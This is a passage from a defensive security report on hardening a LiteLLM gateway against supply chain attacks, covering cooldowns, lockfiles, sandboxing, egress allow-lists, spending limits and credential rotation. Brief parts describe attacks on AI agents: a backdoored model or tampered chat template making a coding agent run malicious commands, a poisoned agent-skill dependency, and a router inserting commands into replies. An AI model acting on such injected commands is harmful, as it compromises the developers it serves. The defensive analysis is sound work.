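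Dependabot therefore exempts security updates from its three-day delay. Slashdot's *New GitHub, PyPI Policies Hope to Boost Supply Chain Security* (2026) quotes GitHub as saying it chose three days because that outlasts most attacks without holding updates back longer than necessary. But the exemption works only after somebody has published an advisory, because an update tool can't recognise a security fix before then. LiteLLM's fix came out before its advisory, so for several days it looked like any other release.

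Cooldowns are also less useful against ordinary bugs than against malware, because registries remove malicious versions but not versions with ordinary mistakes. Between 4 and 10 July, LiteLLM versions 1.91.0 and 1.91.1 broke prompt caching, which lets a provider reuse work on repeated text, for coding sessions that ran through Amazon Bedrock. LiteLLM (2026) says that the affected customers' daily spending rose two- to threefold. If 1.91.0 came out on 4 July, a strict one-week cooldown would have installed it around 11 July and delayed the fix, released on 10 July, until 17 July.

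### New files in old releases

A release on PyPI is a set of files, often one for each operating system and Python version, and pip picks the one that best fits the machine. Until July 2026, maintainers could add files to a release at any time, so an attacker with a stolen upload token could have added a malicious file to a version people had trusted for years. Anyone who had pinned that version by number alone might have received it, and a cooldown based on the release's date would have let it through.

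PyPI now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. According to PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026), discussion of the rule had stalled because some projects used late uploads to support new versions of Python, but it resumed after the March attacks on the packages LiteLLM and Telnyx. PyPI then checked its 15,000 most popular packages, and only 56 had added a file for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*, a discussion among Python developers, gives a wider count of 1,295 projects that had added a file that late for any reason in roughly the past year. These projects will have to publish a new version instead.

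PyPI knows of no attacker who had used this method before the rule was introduced. The rule would not have affected either LiteLLM attack, because the attackers published new versions. It also still allows new files during a release's first 14 days, so an attacker could add one on day ten, and a three-day cooldown based on the release date would accept it. PyPI tells users not to rely on the rule yet, because their tools cannot check whether a release is closed to new files.

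### Lockfiles

A lockfile lists the exact version, and preferably the hash, of every package in a working installation, including transitive dependencies. Installing from it recreates that set. Without a lockfile, installers often pick up new releases automatically. Decan and Mens (2021), cited in the Dependabot study, found that most version rules accept compatible new releases.

A lockfile therefore stops a routine build from automatically pulling in a malicious version. LiteLLM's official Docker image escaped the March attack largely because its build used one. But lockfiles eventually have to be updated, and a developer who did so at noon UTC on 21 October would have locked in LiteLLM 1.107.0 with a matching hash. A lockfile works best with a cooldown because the cooldown controls which versions can enter it.

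A lockfile also covers only the programs that use it. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security firm SafeDep that exploits this gap. A Python script can list its own dependencies in a comment, and uv, a package installer, fetches them when the script runs. SafeDep wrote a harmless script for an agent skill and left the version of one dependency unpinned. If someone later published a malicious version of that dependency, the skill would run it without any change to its own files. An earlier review would not catch the malicious code because it did not exist yet. Pinning the version inside the script prevents this, but the company's lockfile for its own application does not.

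### Opening models where there is nothing to steal

The safest place to load an unfamiliar model is a container or virtual machine that has no network connection or credentials and can read little beyond the model's folder. A pickle file can still run code there, but a reverse shell cannot connect to the attacker and a credential stealer has no keys to take.

Two attacks described earlier depended on access that this set-up removes. Unit 42's researchers entered Google's and Microsoft's clouds through reverse shells in models, and HiddenLayer's attack on the conversion service needed a token that the model file could access. Both attacks worked in demonstrations, which makes them stronger evidence than hypothetical ones. However, the researchers did not test isolation as a defence, so the claim that it would have stopped the attacks is still an inference.

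*S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) reports on a meeting where ten practitioners discussed cutting off a software build's outgoing connections once it has downloaded its dependencies. Participants described this as more reliable than depending only on reputation scores or policy rules. This is the opinion of a small group, and the report gives no measurements.

A model server only has to answer requests, so the company can permanently block its outgoing connections. This doesn't stop a backdoor in the weights or a tampered chat template, because both do harm through the model's ordinary output. If the model writes a malicious command, the coding agent runs it on the developer's machine, outside the sandbox.

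### Limiting where programs can connect

An allow-list for outgoing connections names the few destinations a program may contact and blocks the rest. In both LiteLLM attacks, the malware sent the stolen data to a lookalike domain that no company would have had on its list. With an allow-list, the malware would still have collected the keys but could not have sent them out by that route. An allow-list would also have blocked calls that exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, which let users redirect a call, along with the provider's key, to their own server.

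An allow-list is weak against attackers who use destinations the company has to allow. The Nx malware uploaded what it stole to the victim's own GitHub account. The backdoor in October's LiteLLM release looked up its next server in a file on GitHub. The allow-list would still have blocked that server, unless the attacker had hosted the code on GitHub too. In tests by Liu and colleagues, their policy gate failed every time the malicious file was on an approved domain.

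Data can also leave through DNS, the system that turns domain names into network addresses. StepSecurity warns that malicious packages hide stolen data in DNS lookups. The malware looks up a name made of the stolen data, such as a key, followed by the attacker's domain. The company's DNS server then forwards the lookup to the attacker's server. Allow-lists therefore have to cover DNS lookups as well as connections.

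They also don't protect what the malware can reach inside the cloud. According to StepSecurity, the March malware requested the machine's own credentials from Amazon's metadata service, which provides temporary credentials to programs on a server. It then used live calls to read passwords from Amazon's secret store. A gateway that uses Bedrock has to reach some Amazon services, so its allowlist should name those services individually instead of allowing all of Amazon.

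### Keys that are worth less

Wiz saw the October attacker begin testing stolen Amazon credentials about four and a half hours after the theft. A credential that expired after one hour would have been useless by then. But expiry doesn't help against a faster thief, and Unit 42 has seen resellers use exposed keys within minutes. Expiry also fails if the malware stays on the machine and collects each new key.

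A spending limit caps the bill a thief can run up with a stolen key. If a company has three applications, each with its own key and a limit of $200 a day, someone who steals all three keys can spend at most $600 a day. With separate keys, the company can also tell which application leaked and replace keys one at a time. Spending limits don't stop a thief from reading any data the keys give access to.

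The company needs spending limits both at the gateway and in its account with each provider. LiteLLM's *v1.100.0* adds budgets for groups of users, but these apply only to requests sent through the gateway. A thief who has taken a provider's key from the gateway can bypass them by sending requests directly to the provider. The gateway should not hold a credential that can raise the limit in the provider account.

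### Why a gateway can't be isolated from its keys

A gateway must attach a provider's key to every request it forwards, so an attacker who controls the running gateway can get the keys even if the database stores them encrypted. The company could move the keys to a separate service that adds them after the request leaves the gateway. The attacker then couldn't copy the keys but could still use them by sending requests through that service. The attacker could also read prompts and responses, which the gateway handles in plaintext, so isolation can only partly limit the damage.

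The company can limit who reaches the gateway and where copies of its secrets go. One LiteLLM flaw, fixed in version 1.84.0, concerned the Host header, the line in a web request that names the site the sender wants. According to LiteLLM, someone without a key could, under certain conditions, send a false Host header and reach the gateway's management functions. Exploiting this flaw or the SQL injection flaw required a connection to the gateway, so a private network would have kept out strangers on the internet. Closing the administration pages to the internet does not protect against malware already inside the gateway or employees with valid keys.

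Copies of keys can leak through systems that people don't expect to hold them. In March 2026, LiteLLM found that some custom guardrails, which check requests against a company's rules, caused its gateway to write plaintext API keys into spending logs and monitoring traces. Anyone with access to the monitoring system could read the keys in the traces.

### More providers, more readers

Companies use several providers partly so that one can take over when another fails. If two providers are each down 1% of the time and their outages are unrelated, both are down at once only 0.01% of the time. That cuts expected downtime from about 88 hours a year to 53 minutes.

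The gateway that switches between providers can also fail. In September 2026, one customer's LiteLLM servers ran out of memory because a provider kept failing while Redis, a database the gateway used, was unreachable. The gateway's retries were meant to keep the customer running through the provider's outage, but they caused a worse one. Each retry roughly doubled the size of the gateway's record of failed attempts, until one process used 61 gigabytes of memory and thousands of requests had failed.

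Switching in the middle of a conversation can also break it. OpenAI encrypts some parts of its responses so that only the organisation that received them can send them back. LiteLLM reported in February that follow-up requests failed when the gateway passed them to another organisation's account.

Each extra provider adds another key and another outside company that can read prompts. If the gateway spreads requests evenly over three providers, all three see a share of the company's code every day, while a standby provider sees only what arrives during an outage. For most companies a standby seems better, if they would trust it with the same data. An API router is a poor standby for sensitive work, because an outage elsewhere would send everything through it without anyone having decided to do so.

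### Replacing keys without losing the new ones

Rotation, which means revoking a credential and issuing a new one, can fail, as it did at Aqua Security before the March attack on LiteLLM. Trend Micro (2026) reports that in late February an intruder used a misconfigured workflow to steal the token of aqua-bot, the Trivy service account. Aqua disclosed the theft on 1 March and began replacing its credentials, but on 19 March TeamPCP poisoned Trivy using credentials that still worked.

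Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* quotes Aqua's explanation that the rotation "was not atomic" and lasted a few days. Suppose an intruder holds token A, which can read the place where a project stores token B. If the project replaces B on Monday and A on Wednesday, the intruder can use A on Tuesday to read the new B, and still has access after A is replaced. Aqua says only that this could have happened, but it fits the later attack.

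The remedy is to revoke every credential the intruder might hold before issuing any replacement, and to accept that releases or services will stop for a while. Infected machines also need to be cleaned first, because the October malware ran whenever Python started and would have stolen any new key placed on them. IT-Administrator reports LiteLLM's advice to delete the malicious files without running pip, and preferably to rebuild the environment.

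Rotating every exposed credential can't recover stolen data, and it may miss accounts that the intruder created. In a few cases the October attacker listed the victim's Amazon users and access keys, so those victims should have checked for unfamiliar users and keys as well as replacing their own keys.

### What the example company should do first

Judging from the incidents above, this order of steps gives the company described at the start the most protection for the least work. A company with other dependencies might rank them differently.

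1. Install from lockfiles with hashes, and set a three-day cooldown on updates. This takes a few lines of configuration and would have kept out both malicious LiteLLM releases. The company should fix its LiteLLM Docker image to an exact version too, and one person should follow LiteLLM's security notices with permission to override the delay.
2. Give each application its own provider keys, with a spending limit in the provider's account. This may take an hour, and it caps the bill however the thief got the key. At the API router, the company can keep only a small prepaid balance, if the router allows that.
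3. Stop sending the coding agent's requests through the API router. The change in LiteLLM's settings is tiny, but developers lose the third provider's models for this work. It is still worth doing, because the router could read every file the agent opens and add commands to the replies. The company can keep the router for prompts that contain no secrets and lead to no tool calls.
4. Put the gateway on a private network and restrict its outgoing connections. A gateway contacts few destinations, so the list is short. The same list on developers' laptops would need constant exceptions.
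5. Load the Hugging Face model in a container without credentials or outgoing connections, preferably from a safetensors file. This is a small job, but it ranks below the gateway because the company downloads models rarely and exposes fewer secrets there.
6. Write down every credential, what it can reach and who can revoke it, then practise revoking them all. LiteLLM's forgotten master key is a good argument for having a second person confirm that old keys no longer work.
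7. Run the coding agents in containers that hold one project and none of the developer's personal tokens. This step takes the most work, because developers have to change how they use their machines every day. It is also the only one on the list that limits what a bad command can do once the agent has run it, so a company whose agents work without approval should move it nearer the top.
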